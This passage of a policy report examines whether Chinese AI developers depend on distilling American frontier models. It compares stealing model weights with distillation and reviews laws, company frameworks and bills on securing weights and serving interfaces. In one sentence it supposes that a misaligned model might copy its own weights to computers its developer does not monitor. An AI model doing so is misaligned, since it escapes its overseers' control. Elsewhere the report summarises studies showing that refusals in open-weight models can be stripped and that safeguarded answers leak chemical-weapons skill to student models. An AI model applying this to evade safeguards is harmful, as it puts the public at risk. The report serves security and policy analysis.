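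K3's lag behind American models depends heavily on the measure. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) compared two indexes the day after K3's announcement. On the Artificial Analysis index, which leans towards short coding tasks and tasks that use software tools, K3 matched American models about six weeks old. On Epoch's index, it matched models about five months old. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests Moonshot listed, but the list included no cyber or biology tests and little advanced mathematics. On Epoch's FrontierMath problems, K3 was still behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

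The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier on 70 tests of narrow cyber skills (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. It was somewhat longer than four to seven months on simulated networks that require long sequences of steps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months in October.

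| Source | Models compared | Skills | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | Open-weight and closed | General | 3 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open-weight and closed | General | 4 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American | General (Epoch's index) | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American | Everyday use (Artificial Analysis) | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Open-weight and closed | Cyber | 6 to 10 |
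| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

These figures probably make the rivals look closer than they are. According to Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open models with the same scores. American companies also hold back some of their strongest models, and the lag is measured only from public release. scaling01 projects that Chinese models will not match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, until about March 2027.

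SCSP also uses Epoch's index, but to compare the two countries. The American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then grew to 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Fable 5 scored 163 and K3 scored 158. scaling01 reports 160 and 155.5, so the lead in July 2026 was about five points by either set of figures.

SCSP warns that "convergence does not establish causation", and the dates support this caution. Nearly all the convergence happened before February 2025, and none of the published counts of extracted exchanges clearly covers that period. During 2025, when the American agencies say DeepSeek was distilling a dozen models, the American lead grew. People who think distillation is decisive can reply that Chinese researchers were already training on GPT-4's answers before then, and that the lead would have grown faster without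 distillation. Scores alone cannot refute these arguments. The January 2025 figure also partly reflects timing, because R1 came out before the next round of American releases.

### What happened when providers closed a source

If rivals depended on distillation, their progress should slow some months after providers hid their models' reasoning or cut off access. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from the start, yet several other developers released reasoning models within months. Google stopped showing Gemini's traces after the s1 team had used them, and the American lead grew in 2025. But o3 and GPT-5, which American developers released that year, could also explain the larger lead, and rivals could still read R1's traces.

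Access bans make a poor test, because Anthropic reported more Chinese traffic after its first bans. The repairs that stopped Panfilov and colleagues in the summer of 2026 are a better candidate, but a model released that autumn would still have been trained on material collected earlier, so any effect would appear only in later releases. Epoch's cyber estimate for October is slightly longer than AISI's for July, but they used different tests.

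scaling01 looked for the opposite signal, a date when Chinese progress sped up unnaturally. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese models have improved faster than American ones since some point between August and October 2025. scaling01 does not think much of this as a way to date the start of large-scale distillation, and lists other explanations. It is easier to follow a known direction than to find one, the index rewards skills that reinforcement learning improves readily, and a study of the two fastest-rising companies selects for success.

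### The argument that rivals depend on it

The American agencies' case for calling distillation the "critical core" of Chinese AI development rests mostly on how much effort Chinese companies put into it. Kratsios says Moonshot built an internal platform that could switch quickly between ways of reaching American models, which a company would be unlikely to do if distillation didn't help. Zvi Mowshowitz reasonably objects in *On Kimi K3* that Moonshot would do it even if it helped only a little.

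CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) argues that distillation might matter more to China than to others because export controls have left Chinese developers with a large and growing shortage of computing power, which American models' answers can help make up for. Interconnects also describes distillation as a shortcut to more computing power, and one far easier to arrange than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. Wildeford adds that the gains build up, because a better model is a better starting point for developing the next one.

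The claim about Fable and K3 is the weakest part of this case, because Moonshot announced K3 so soon after Fable's release. Lambert thinks Fable probably had no effect as a teacher. *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports similar doubts among other experts. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who saw no evidence for the claim and pointed to K3's own technical innovations. Mowshowitz disagrees with Lambert about Fable's role. He thinks distillation from Claude, probably largely from Fable, clearly contributed to K3 but was "nothing close to the whole story".

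He thinks size explains more, since K3 performs about as expected for a model with 2.8 trillion weights, and its preliminary score on Epoch's index fits the existing trend for Chinese models. Kratsios's own accusation supports this reading, because he also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and used more of them in Thailand. If so, part of K3's strength came from computing power that export controls were supposed to deny Moonshot.

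Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking site Arena, told The Information that K3 challenges the perception that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. K3 topped one of Arena's coding rankings, ahead of Fable 5, and an imitator should not beat the model it learned from. But Arena ranks models by users' votes, and in this ranking users vote on how appealing a web page is. Gudibande and colleagues found that human judges easily mistake a copied style for ability, so imitators should do especially well on Arena.

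### The argument that reinforcement learning matters more

Lambert argues that distillation matters mainly near the start of post-training, when a developer collects around a million prompts with good answers from a stronger model and fine-tunes on them. This helps most in fields where the developer's model is weak, such as the research-level physics problems of the CritPt test, on which American laboratories are far ahead. The later work of generating and filtering more data and running extensive reinforcement learning takes much longer and adds most of the performance. Fine-tuning contributed a larger share of performance before developers scaled up reinforcement learning, so Lambert expects distillation to keep losing importance.

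He also doubts that rivals use the strongest models to grade their students' attempts during reinforcement learning. Such grading is noisy, and doing it at scale with a model like Fable would cost too much. The strongest models are also not always the best teachers. Lambert says the open projects that publish their methods have struggled to switch to them, and a smaller, surprising model often works best. If an open-weight model can serve as the teacher, closing American companies' serving interfaces would achieve less than their lobbyists hope.

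The best reply to Lambert uses his own figures. In February he estimated that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The whole fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 held 20 billion. He concluded that the data from these exchanges could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, and Anthropic's later counts are far higher.

Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, goes further and calls the effect of distillation oversold. He argues that the large gains come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where a model trains on its own attempts and training on another model's text is harmful. In his view, borrowed reasoning only solves the "cold start", in which a model that never gets a problem right earns no reward and cannot improve. A few good examples get it past that point.

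Millidge's main evidence is DeepSeek's first reasoning model, which the company trained by reinforcement learning alone on a pretrained base model, with no example reasoning. It was less efficient and its output was somewhat odd, but it worked. Microsoft says it has since done the same. Millidge is sceptical that Microsoft removed every reasoning trace from its data, because they are now all over the internet. The same doubt applies less strongly to DeepSeek's base model, whose training data, by the company's own account, included AI-generated answers from the web. Reinforcement learning alone also did much worse than distillation when DeepSeek compared the two on small models.

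Millidge accepts that distillation is useful and says Zyphra does it too, but he argues that rivals could replace it with work by human experts. American laboratories pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to have experts solve problems and write down their reasoning, which he describes as distilling from humans. He says China has plenty of experts, and its laboratories prefer to distill from models because it is cheaper.

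Kevin Xu, who visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories, is less sure about the supply. He writes in the newsletter Interconnected that China has no developed industry selling such data, and that one team found local vendors too poor to use. He still thinks money can solve the shortage, so losing access would be a "temporary setback". He expected it to hurt independent companies such as Moonshot most, because large groups have data from their own businesses. Anthropic has since accused two such groups, Alibaba and Xiaomi, and attributed its largest count to Alibaba, so large groups evidently still wanted Claude's answers despite having their own data.

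### Compute, copying and talent

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) roughly estimates how much distillation helps rivals keep up. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Companies with much smaller budgets could stay close to the leaders by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training on their outputs.

Epoch finds little reason to expect more invention from the poorer companies. Most notable advances came from organisations with the most computing, which can test more ideas and pay more for talent. Copying methods helps poorer companies, and an announcement can prompt them to start. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, a small academic team had come close to reproducing it from limited public information. Other companies followed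 OpenAI's o1 in a similar way, much as Soviet designers learned from the Bravo test that a large hydrogen bomb was possible. But leading companies copy too, especially from rivals that publish their models.

Epoch considers distillation the most promising of the three and thinks it might let a company match a given level of capability with several times less compute, but the evidence is thin. Training Qwen models on R1's output saved several times the pre-training compute on science questions and vastly more on contest mathematics, and Epoch is suspicious of both figures because they differ so much. Olmo 3 beat comparable open models after training on a sixth of the tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold gap several times without closing it, and that compute is the largest factor.

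On that guess, if capability rises roughly with the logarithm of computing power, as developers generally assume, a saving of three to five times would cover about half to 70 per cent of a tenfold gap. Distillation could then explain much of how Chinese companies stay within months of the frontier, and computing power why they remain behind. The estimate should be lowered, however, because American companies also distill their own models, with full access to the reasoning, and only the difference between the two sides' gains helps a rival catch up.

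### Matched training runs

Nobody has published the experiment needed to separate these explanations. A laboratory would train four copies of one strong pretrained base model with the same computing budget and the same reinforcement learning problems. Before reinforcement learning, one copy would learn from a closed frontier model's answers, a second from an open-weight model's, a third from the base model's own best attempts, and a fourth from solutions written by paid experts. The laboratory would test all four on problems newer than any of the training data, both before and after reinforcement learning.

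Lambert and Millidge would expect the copies to start far apart and finish close together. If the first copy kept a large lead over the other three, the American agencies would have the evidence they lack. If the second did as well as the first, rivals would be gaining from distillation without needing closed models. The laboratory could express the result in Epoch's terms by continuing to train the slower copies and recording how much extra computing they needed to catch up.

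The base model is the hardest part to get right, because any recent collection of web text contains answers from ChatGPT, Claude and their successors. A second base model, trained only on text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, would be a useful check. Repeating the whole comparison at several model sizes would show whether the gain from distillation shrinks or grows as the student approaches its teacher, which small-model experiments leave open.

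OpenAI and Anthropic could both run this experiment without breaching anyone's terms of service. Anthropic could start by publishing the results of its own distillation experiments beside the scores of an identical student model that never saw Claude's output. Even a perfect experiment would not measure how fast Chinese companies could hire experts or improve their own teacher models once they stopped getting the answers, which depends on their money and how much warning they get.

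## What stolen weights provide that distillation does not

A thief who copies a developer's weights has the original model, while a distiller has only an imitation trained on that model's answers. The value of securing the weights therefore depends on how much more a thief gains than a distiller.

### Theft and distillation compared

To run stolen weights, a thief must also know how the model uses them in its calculations. Google's open-weight model Gemma took a fair amount of effort to run properly, even though outsiders had a paper describing it and a faulty implementation. For an unreleased model, a contributor to *How useful could stolen AI model weights be*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, guessed that working this out could take anything from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how unusual the design is. That range is too wide to be of much use, and the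 contributor thought it unrealistic that thieves would have only the weights, since they would probably take important parts of the developer's code too.

Once the weights are stolen, the thief needs no training run, only computers that can hold the model. Banerjee's informal post *Why Steal Model Weights?* argues that a state such as Russia couldn't make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and the scale to match OpenAI's prices. Private use by a few hundred analysts would take far less hardware.

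*AI Distillation Attacks*, a report from the AI policy think tank IAPS, concludes that export controls can limit distillation because a distiller needs a strong base model and computers to train it. Epoch AI adds that a rival will probably still have to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning to get a model that reasons well across many kinds of task. Small students also lose much more capability than large ones. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, R1's 1.5-billion-weight student scored 33.8 per cent, little more than half the score of the 32-billion-weight student.

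The answers used for distillation can be cheap. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens of text, which would cost $100,000 at the $25 per million assumed earlier. Nobody has published what it costs to steal a model's weights. Banerjee guesses that some governments might pay more than $100 million for a stolen frontier model, but doubts that it would be worth that much while open models trail by only a couple of months.

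Both the thief and the distiller end up with model weights, so both can remove their model's refusals. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that this can require no further training, even when the developer has built in defences against tampering.

| | Stealing the weights | Distilling the model | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The whole model, if the thief can also get or rebuild the code that runs it | Some of its skills, and fewer for a small student | *How useful could stolen AI model weights be*; Epoch AI |
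| Base model and training | Neither, only computers to run the model | A strong base model, fine-tuning and probably reinforcement learning | Epoch AI; IAPS |
| Delay | Time to copy the file and get it running | Time to collect answers and train, repeated for each new model | Reasoning |
| Cost | Unknown | From about $100,000 for answers, plus training | Calculated from Epoch AI's token count |
| Chance of detection | Lower if the thief uses the model in private, higher if the thief publishes or sells it | High for millions of requests, low for conversations bought from others | Banerjee; Tom's Hardware |
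| Removing safeguards | Possible, and leaves every skill the developer trained | Possible, but leaves only the skills that reached the student | *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*; reasoning |
| Models never offered to the public | Available | Unavailable, because outsiders can't query them | Reasoning |

Each request gives the provider another chance to notice a distiller. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI completely stopped the July extraction campaign four weeks after it began. Someone who steals the weights may need to get in only once, and the developer can't recall the file. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to react to a secret passphrase, then type the phrase into any service it suspects of running a stolen copy. That would catch a thief who sells access or publishes the weights, but not one who keeps the model on a closed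 network.

### Models and skills withheld from the public

The last row of the table gives the best remaining reason to lock weights. Epoch AI points out that leading developers could reserve their most powerful models for themselves or selected customers, which would make it hard for rivals to keep up by distillation. A thief could still copy an unreleased model, because its weights are stored on the developer's computers.

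OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went unreleased for at least a month in 2026. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that OpenAI paused some internal work about a month before the September launch because of Astra's cyber skills. OpenAI rated these skills "Critical", meaning that, given favourable conditions, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without a human directing the individual steps. OpenAI first released the model to vetted members of Daybreak, its programme for security organisations, and promised everyone else access soon. Until the launch, a rival could not have distilled Astra by querying it, but could have obtained the whole model by stealing its weights.

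A provider can put a model on general sale and still withhold a skill by making the model refuse to use it. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* reports that Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5 per cent of a set of advanced cyber requests, such as developing chains of exploits, with its standard safeguards. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for approved security researchers, completed 95 per cent. These are OpenAI's own results, and refusals don't account for the whole gap, because the cyber version also had extra training. But Sol's weights presumably contain much of the skill that its safeguards hold back, and a thief could remove the safeguards.

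In November OpenAI did the same with Astra. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a version trained to find exploitable flaws and confirm them within limits that researchers set. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), OpenAI offered it at first only to selected customers in Daybreak Red, the programme's tier for specialised security work. The cyber version beat Astra on most cyber tasks, including those that Astra attempted without refusing. Some of its skill must therefore come from training that Astra never had, and a perfect copy of Astra would lack that skill.

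This protection depends on who gets access. OpenAI verifies customers' identities, monitors their use and has them sign legal statements. It also plans to extend GPT-6 Cyber to everyone in Daybreak Red. Business Standard reports that OpenAI lets partners such as Accenture, IBM and Palo Alto Networks build its cyber models into their own products. Distillers could get answers through any of these partners, as they reportedly got Claude's through intermediaries. Still, a provider can watch a short list of approved customers far more closely than millions of anonymous accounts.

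### Whether harmless answers carry the withheld skill

Refusing dangerous requests doesn't fully protect a skill if another model can learn part of it from answers to harmless requests. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) tested this for chemical weapons skills in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*. They trained their main student model, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights that never refuses, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 5,000 questions about making harmless chemicals. They then graded the student's answers to eight weapons tasks that Claude's safeguards should block.

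They measured how much of the gap between the untrained student and an unrestricted Claude 3.5 Sonnet the training had closed:

share recovered = (trained student − untrained student) / (teacher − untrained student)

For instance, if the untrained student scored 1, the teacher 3 and the trained student 1.8, the trained student would have recovered 40 per cent of the gap. The Llama student recovered 38.8 per cent. Students trained on their own answers or on chemistry textbooks gained little or got worse, so Claude's answers must have supplied something that those sources did not.

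Another AI model assigned the grades by comparing written instructions, which does not show that the instructions would work. The grader agreed with human chemical weapons experts on 88 per cent of pairs, but it marked answers down for only about half of the mistakes the team had planted in them, and one such mistake could ruin a real procedure.

Training on answers about weapons recovered 50.9 per cent of the gap, while training on a comparable set of harmless answers recovered 33.7 per cent, so the safeguards' refusals prevented about a third of the gain. Subject matter made a larger difference. Answers about biology recovered 16.9 per cent and answers about inorganic chemistry 11.2 per cent, which suggests that a provider would need to restrict only the subjects closest to the dangerous one.

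Those restrictions would be a heavy burden on customers. Kaunismaa and colleagues also tried a version of Claude behind very strict classifiers, which refused 99.92 per cent of their first set of harmless chemistry questions. They still collected about 4,000 usable answers by asking other harmless questions, and a student model trained on those answers did as well as one taught by an unguarded model.

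Better teachers also leaked more. Harmless answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus recovered 71.1 per cent of the gap to the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not the same as 71 per cent of what Opus itself could do. A provider may therefore give away more of a dangerous skill with each new model, even if its refusal rules stay the same.

The experiment concerned chemistry, and nobody has published an equivalent for cyber skills. OpenAI's study of cyber skills had no student without a teacher for comparison. Transfer could be stronger than in chemistry, because a defender who finds a flaw has already done much of an attacker's work, or weaker, because a working exploit can take a long series of attempts that ordinary programming answers never show. Either way, harmless answers from the general version of Astra can pass on only the skills that version has. The extra skill that GPT-6 Cyber gained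 from its own training is available only to its approved customers and to anyone who has its weights.

### A simple model of the months gained

The value of theft and distillation can be put on one scale by counting how many months each would move a rival forward. Suppose that a rival who did not distill would trail the best public model by G months, and that the developer's best internal model is L months ahead of its public one. Distillation closes a share d of G. Then

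gain from theft = G + L

gain from distillation = d × G

share of theft's gain that locked weights still protect = 1 − dG / (G + L)

With G = 8, L = 3 and d = 0.5, stealing the weights gains 11 months and distillation gains 4. Locking the weights therefore protects 7 of the 11 months, or about 64 per cent. The table shows how that share changes with G held at 8.

| Internal lead, L | d = 0.25 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.75 | d = 1 |
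|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| 3 months | 82% | 64% | 45% | 27% |
| 6 months | 86% | 71% | 57% | 43% |
| 12 months | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% |

The first row also applies to a thief who steals only a model that is already on sale. If distillation worked perfectly, stealing that model would add nothing. If the developer's internal model were six months ahead of the one on sale, securing the internal model's weights would protect 43 per cent of the gain even against perfect distillation.

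Nobody has measured d, and CNAS estimates that the training runs needed to measure it would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The evidence from released models doesn't settle its value. The share that Kaunismaa and colleagues recovered can't be used as d, because theirs is a share of a test score on one subject, while d is a share of a lag in months.

The number of months protected, unlike the share, can be estimated without knowing d. After distilling, the rival trails by (1 − d)G months, and theft would gain it those months plus L. Outsiders can observe the current lag, which approximates (1 − d)G because today's rivals have presumably already distilled a good deal. Epoch AI puts open-weight models about four months behind closed ones on average, so with L = 3 a theft would be worth about seven months more than distillation, whatever the value of d. But d does affect how far rivals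 would fall behind without access to answers. Today's four-month lag would become five months if d is 0.2 and 20 months if d is 0.8.

This estimate could be wrong in either direction. Benchmarks probably make the rivals look closer than they are, which would make theft more valuable, but the rivals may have unreleased models of their own, which would make it less valuable. L is also uncertain. Astra's month of waiting gives only a minimum for one model, and if a developer never sells a skill to the public, L for that skill keeps growing until some public model acquires it.

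The formula also treats theft as a one-time gain. A stolen model doesn't improve, and in the example the rival's own programme would catch up with it after 11 months, whereas a distiller can return for every new release. Banerjee thinks a thief might get only one chance, because the developer would then tighten its security. But Banerjee considers an unreleased model most worth stealing if it speeds up AI research, and imagines one that makes research five times faster. Three months with that model would equal 15 months of work at the old pace. The fivefold figure is illustrative, and a shortage of chips for experiments would probably limit the thief to a much smaller speed-up, but any speed-up would make theft worth more than G + L.

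### Who would still steal the weights

A company that wants to sell a competitive model probably wouldn't bother stealing weights if queries could take it much of the way. Toner (2026), testifying to a Senate committee, said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all judged distillation to be a breach of their terms of service, which is a matter of contract. LawAI, a legal research organisation, thinks trade secret law would be hard to apply to distillation because anyone with an account can see ordinary outputs. A company that sold a stolen model would run a much greater legal risk, and the owner might recognise the product. Distillation still carries some legal risk, as CNAS thinks that using fraudulent credentials to access American models may count as wire fraud.

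An intelligence service may want the cyber skills that the public version of a model refuses to use, and it would not want to send its questions to an American company that keeps logs. It also has people whose job is breaking into networks. CNAS lists industrial espionage and distillation as separate parts of China's effort to get around export controls, and the distillers that American agencies named in September are commercial AI companies. That fits with theft and distillation attracting different actors, although the agencies were writing only about distillation, and one government can support both.

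Banerjee mentions two other cases where distillation is no substitute for the weights. An activist might steal the weights to publish them, and a misaligned model might copy its own weights to computers that its developer doesn't monitor.

The separation between actors no longer holds once a distiller publishes its model. A criminal group that could neither break into OpenAI nor run a training campaign can download Kimi K3 and get whatever it learned from American models. CNAS adds that other Chinese developers can then distill from such models freely. A government that stole an unreleased model would more likely keep it, because Banerjee expects that publishing it would harm the government's diplomatic relations. In the example, theft would give one state all 11 months, while distillation followed by open release would give 4 months to anyone with enough computers to run the model.

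## Whether laws, policies and laboratory frameworks cover the serving interface

The first security standards for frontier models focused on theft of the weights file, which they cover in detail. They treat the serving interface mainly as a place where someone might ask for dangerous help. Since April 2026, American officials and members of Congress have produced a second group of documents about distillation, most of which don't cover the weights file. No document in either group clearly requires a company to protect its interface against distillation.

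### Standards for the weights file

*Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND's 2024 study and the usual reference on weight security, lists 38 ways to get at a developer's weights, including stolen passwords, compromised suppliers and bribed staff. It also proposes five security levels, each defined by the attacker that a developer should be able to stop.

| Security level | Attacker the developer should be able to stop |
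|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND gave these attackers rough budgets, from about $1,000 for an amateur to as much as $1 billion for a state's top-priority operation. Epoch AI's estimate for distilling R1 implies about $100,000 worth of answers, which a level 3 attacker could afford. But a distiller doesn't fit on RAND's scale, because raising the weights' protection from level 3 to level 5 would not make those answers harder to buy. RAND's catalogue includes extraction through queries, and its researchers recommended hardening the interfaces that give access to a model. They aimed to keep weights from leaking through an interface, whereas a distiller takes the answers that the interface exists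 to provide.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale. The September 2025 version recommends level 2 for a model that could give serious help with cyberattacks and level 4 for one that could automate AI research. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since replaced, required protection against criminal groups and corporate espionage teams but not against the most capable states. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 calls for security controls once a model is rated "High" for a dangerous skill.

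All three companies also promised safeguards against misuse of the interface, such as blocking requests for help with weapons. Most of a distiller's requests are harmless, so these safeguards let them through, but Kaunismaa and colleagues found that answers to harmless chemistry questions can transmit part of a dangerous skill. A company could therefore keep every promise in its framework and still leak some of the capability that led it to secure the weights.

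The companies act against distillation mostly as a business decision, outside these frameworks. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, reports that Anthropic introduced a feature called "preserved thinking", which stops users from changing a conversation's history and so makes reasoning harder to extract. Developers who trim old conversations to save money may dislike the feature, and Anthropic could withdraw it without breaking a promise.

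European rules have more legal force. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and providers can sign the 2025 code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories to its safety and security chapter agree to protect unpublished weights and to harden any interface that can reach them, for example by limiting how much data can pass out. The drafters, like RAND, were worried about the weights themselves leaking.

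That chapter's security commitment requires signatories to guard model weights, but it exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. If a rival distills a frontier model and publishes the student's weights, every commercial model weaker than the student becomes exempt. The exemption is sensible, since a thief would gain little by stealing such a model, but it means that distillation through an unguarded interface can gradually shrink the set of models whose weights must be guarded.

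California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer. The law has no equivalent clause on distillation.

### Washington's response to distillation

Michael Kratsios's memorandum of 23 April 2026, NSTM-4, addresses the extraction of AI capabilities through queries. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026), Kratsios accepted that distilled models do not fully replicate the originals, but wrote that they let foreign companies offer products that perform comparably on selected benchmarks at lower cost. He committed the government to telling companies about the tactics and actors involved, helping companies coordinate, working with them on best practices and exploring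 ways to hold foreign actors accountable. These commitments put no obligation on companies, and the last is only to consider options.

IAPS found three gaps in the memorandum. Kratsios did not connect distillation with chip exports, did not mention Chinese companies renting advanced chips in other countries, and did not say which legal powers the government would use. The Commerce Department has since dealt with part of the rental problem. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that the department's new rule covers some overseas data centres that provide large amounts of advanced computing remotely to companies headquartered in China. The rule took effect on 19 November, and some operators already providing the service need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. It restricts distillation by limiting the computing that companies need to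 train on the answers they collect.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, is the only American document that covers both model weights and the serving interface. It gives defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced AI, "including from malicious distillation attacks". Companies have no obligation to take part. Officials may offer to help vet staff and protect data centres, which would guard the weights, and to share threat intelligence, which would help protect the interface as well.

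The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI is entirely about the serving interface. The agencies recommend that American companies detect suspicious accounts and prompts, subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and share intelligence with other model providers, cloud companies and services that resell access. In October, two members of the House introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act. The bill would have NIST, the standards agency, work with industry to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for preventing them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

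The government has threatened more penalties than it has imposed. The Straits Times quotes Scott Bessent's warning of 23 July that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". The Commerce Department keeps the Entity List, and foreign organisations on it need a licence to receive many American goods and technologies. Zhou found that by mid-October the department had not added any Chinese open-weight developer to the list over distillation.

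### The House bill

The main bill in Congress is the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283). Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced it on 15 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week later.

The bill applies to "closed-source" models, whose owners keep the weights private and offer access on their own terms through an interface they control. It defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of such a model's capabilities to replicate, develop, train or improve another model, through querying that does at least one of three things:

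- gets round access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
- uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials;
- breaks terms of service that forbid training other models on the outputs.

Officials could infer the purpose of the queries from their volume and timing, their concentration on particular skills, or coordination across several accounts. Someone who broke into a data centre and copied the weights would fall outside the definition because they had not queried the model. The bill's opening findings nonetheless list weights among what extraction attacks acquire, although no published method extracts more than the last layer of a commercial language model.

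Critics object that under the bill, a breach of terms of service alone would be enough for federal sanctions. 何 (2026) explains in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* that these terms are an unstable basis for sanctions because they are private contracts that differ between companies and can change often. The suggested remedy is to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill's aim but wants changes so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research.

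The bill's definition of an "entity of concern" widens the problem because it covers any foreign person who attempts an extraction attack, as well as companies based in China or Russia and those under their control. A Canadian student who fine-tuned a small model on a provider's answers in breach of its terms would meet the definition, and the President could block the student's American assets. A president probably wouldn't do this, but a Canadian university's lawyers would have to consider the risk. An American student who did the same would face no penalty under the bill.

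Another part of the bill may be too narrow. Officials would have 180 days to assess who has carried out attacks, and a committee would have to vote within 210 days on additions to the Entity List. As introduced, the clause on that vote refers to entities identified by the routine checks that follow the first assessment, so read literally it would not require a vote on companies named in the first assessment. Those companies would presumably include the six that the agencies have already accused. The Commerce Department could still list them under its existing powers, and the President could still impose sanctions.

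H.R. 8283 was not yet law in mid-November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged Congress to pass it. Supporters had hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to include three measures on chips and chipmaking equipment, but does not name H.R. 8283 among them.

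| Text | Stored weights | Serving interface | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND study, 2024 | Five security levels | As a route to the weights | Advice |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks, 2025 versions | Yes | Against misuse | The companies' own promises |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Yes | As a route to the weights, and against misuse | Optional, but the AI Act's cybersecurity duty binds |
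| California SB 53 | Yes | No clause on distillation | Binding on large developers |
| NSTM-4, April 2026 | No | Against distillation | Commits only the government |
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | Yes | Against distillation | Directs agencies; companies may decline |
| NSA, CISA and FBI advisory, September 2026 | No | Against distillation | Recommendations |
| H.R. 8283 | No | Against distillation | Not law; would penalise foreign attackers, with no security duty for providers |
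| AI Cyber Defense Act | Not specified | Against distillation | Not law; standards would be voluntary |

### One set of rules or two

One argument for a single regime is that the reason for protecting weights also applies to outputs. If a developer guards a model because it could help someone attack a power grid, it has the same reason to guard against answers that give customers part of that skill. Separate rules also distort spending. A company whose auditors check only the weights file will spend its money on protecting that file, even when another analyst watching for distillers would achieve more than another guard. In the earlier example of a rival eight months behind, stealing the file would have gained the rival eleven months, and it still gained four when the file was perfectly protected.

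People who prefer separate regimes can point out that protecting weights and protecting an interface have different goals. A developer can limit access to the weights to a few dozen people and aim for no outsider ever getting a copy. The only way to protect an interface that completely is to shut it off. Its controls can make distillation slower, more expensive or easier to notice, so a standard for it has to say how much leakage is acceptable. According to Interconnects, it is almost impossible to stop distillation completely when operators can spread their access over so many accounts and services. A single set of rules could be too strict for the interface, or could let companies treat slow leakage of the weights as acceptable too.

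For decades, nuclear regulators have kept separate documents on guarding material and on what suppliers may sell or teach. That seems the better approach for AI, provided the same dangerous capability triggers both sets of rules. Each interface control would then need its own justification, because these controls burden customers who have done nothing wrong, whereas a lock on the weights file hardly affects them.

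### Identity checks

The agencies recommend stronger verification of account holders and closer monitoring of single subscriptions with the throughput of a whole company, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*.

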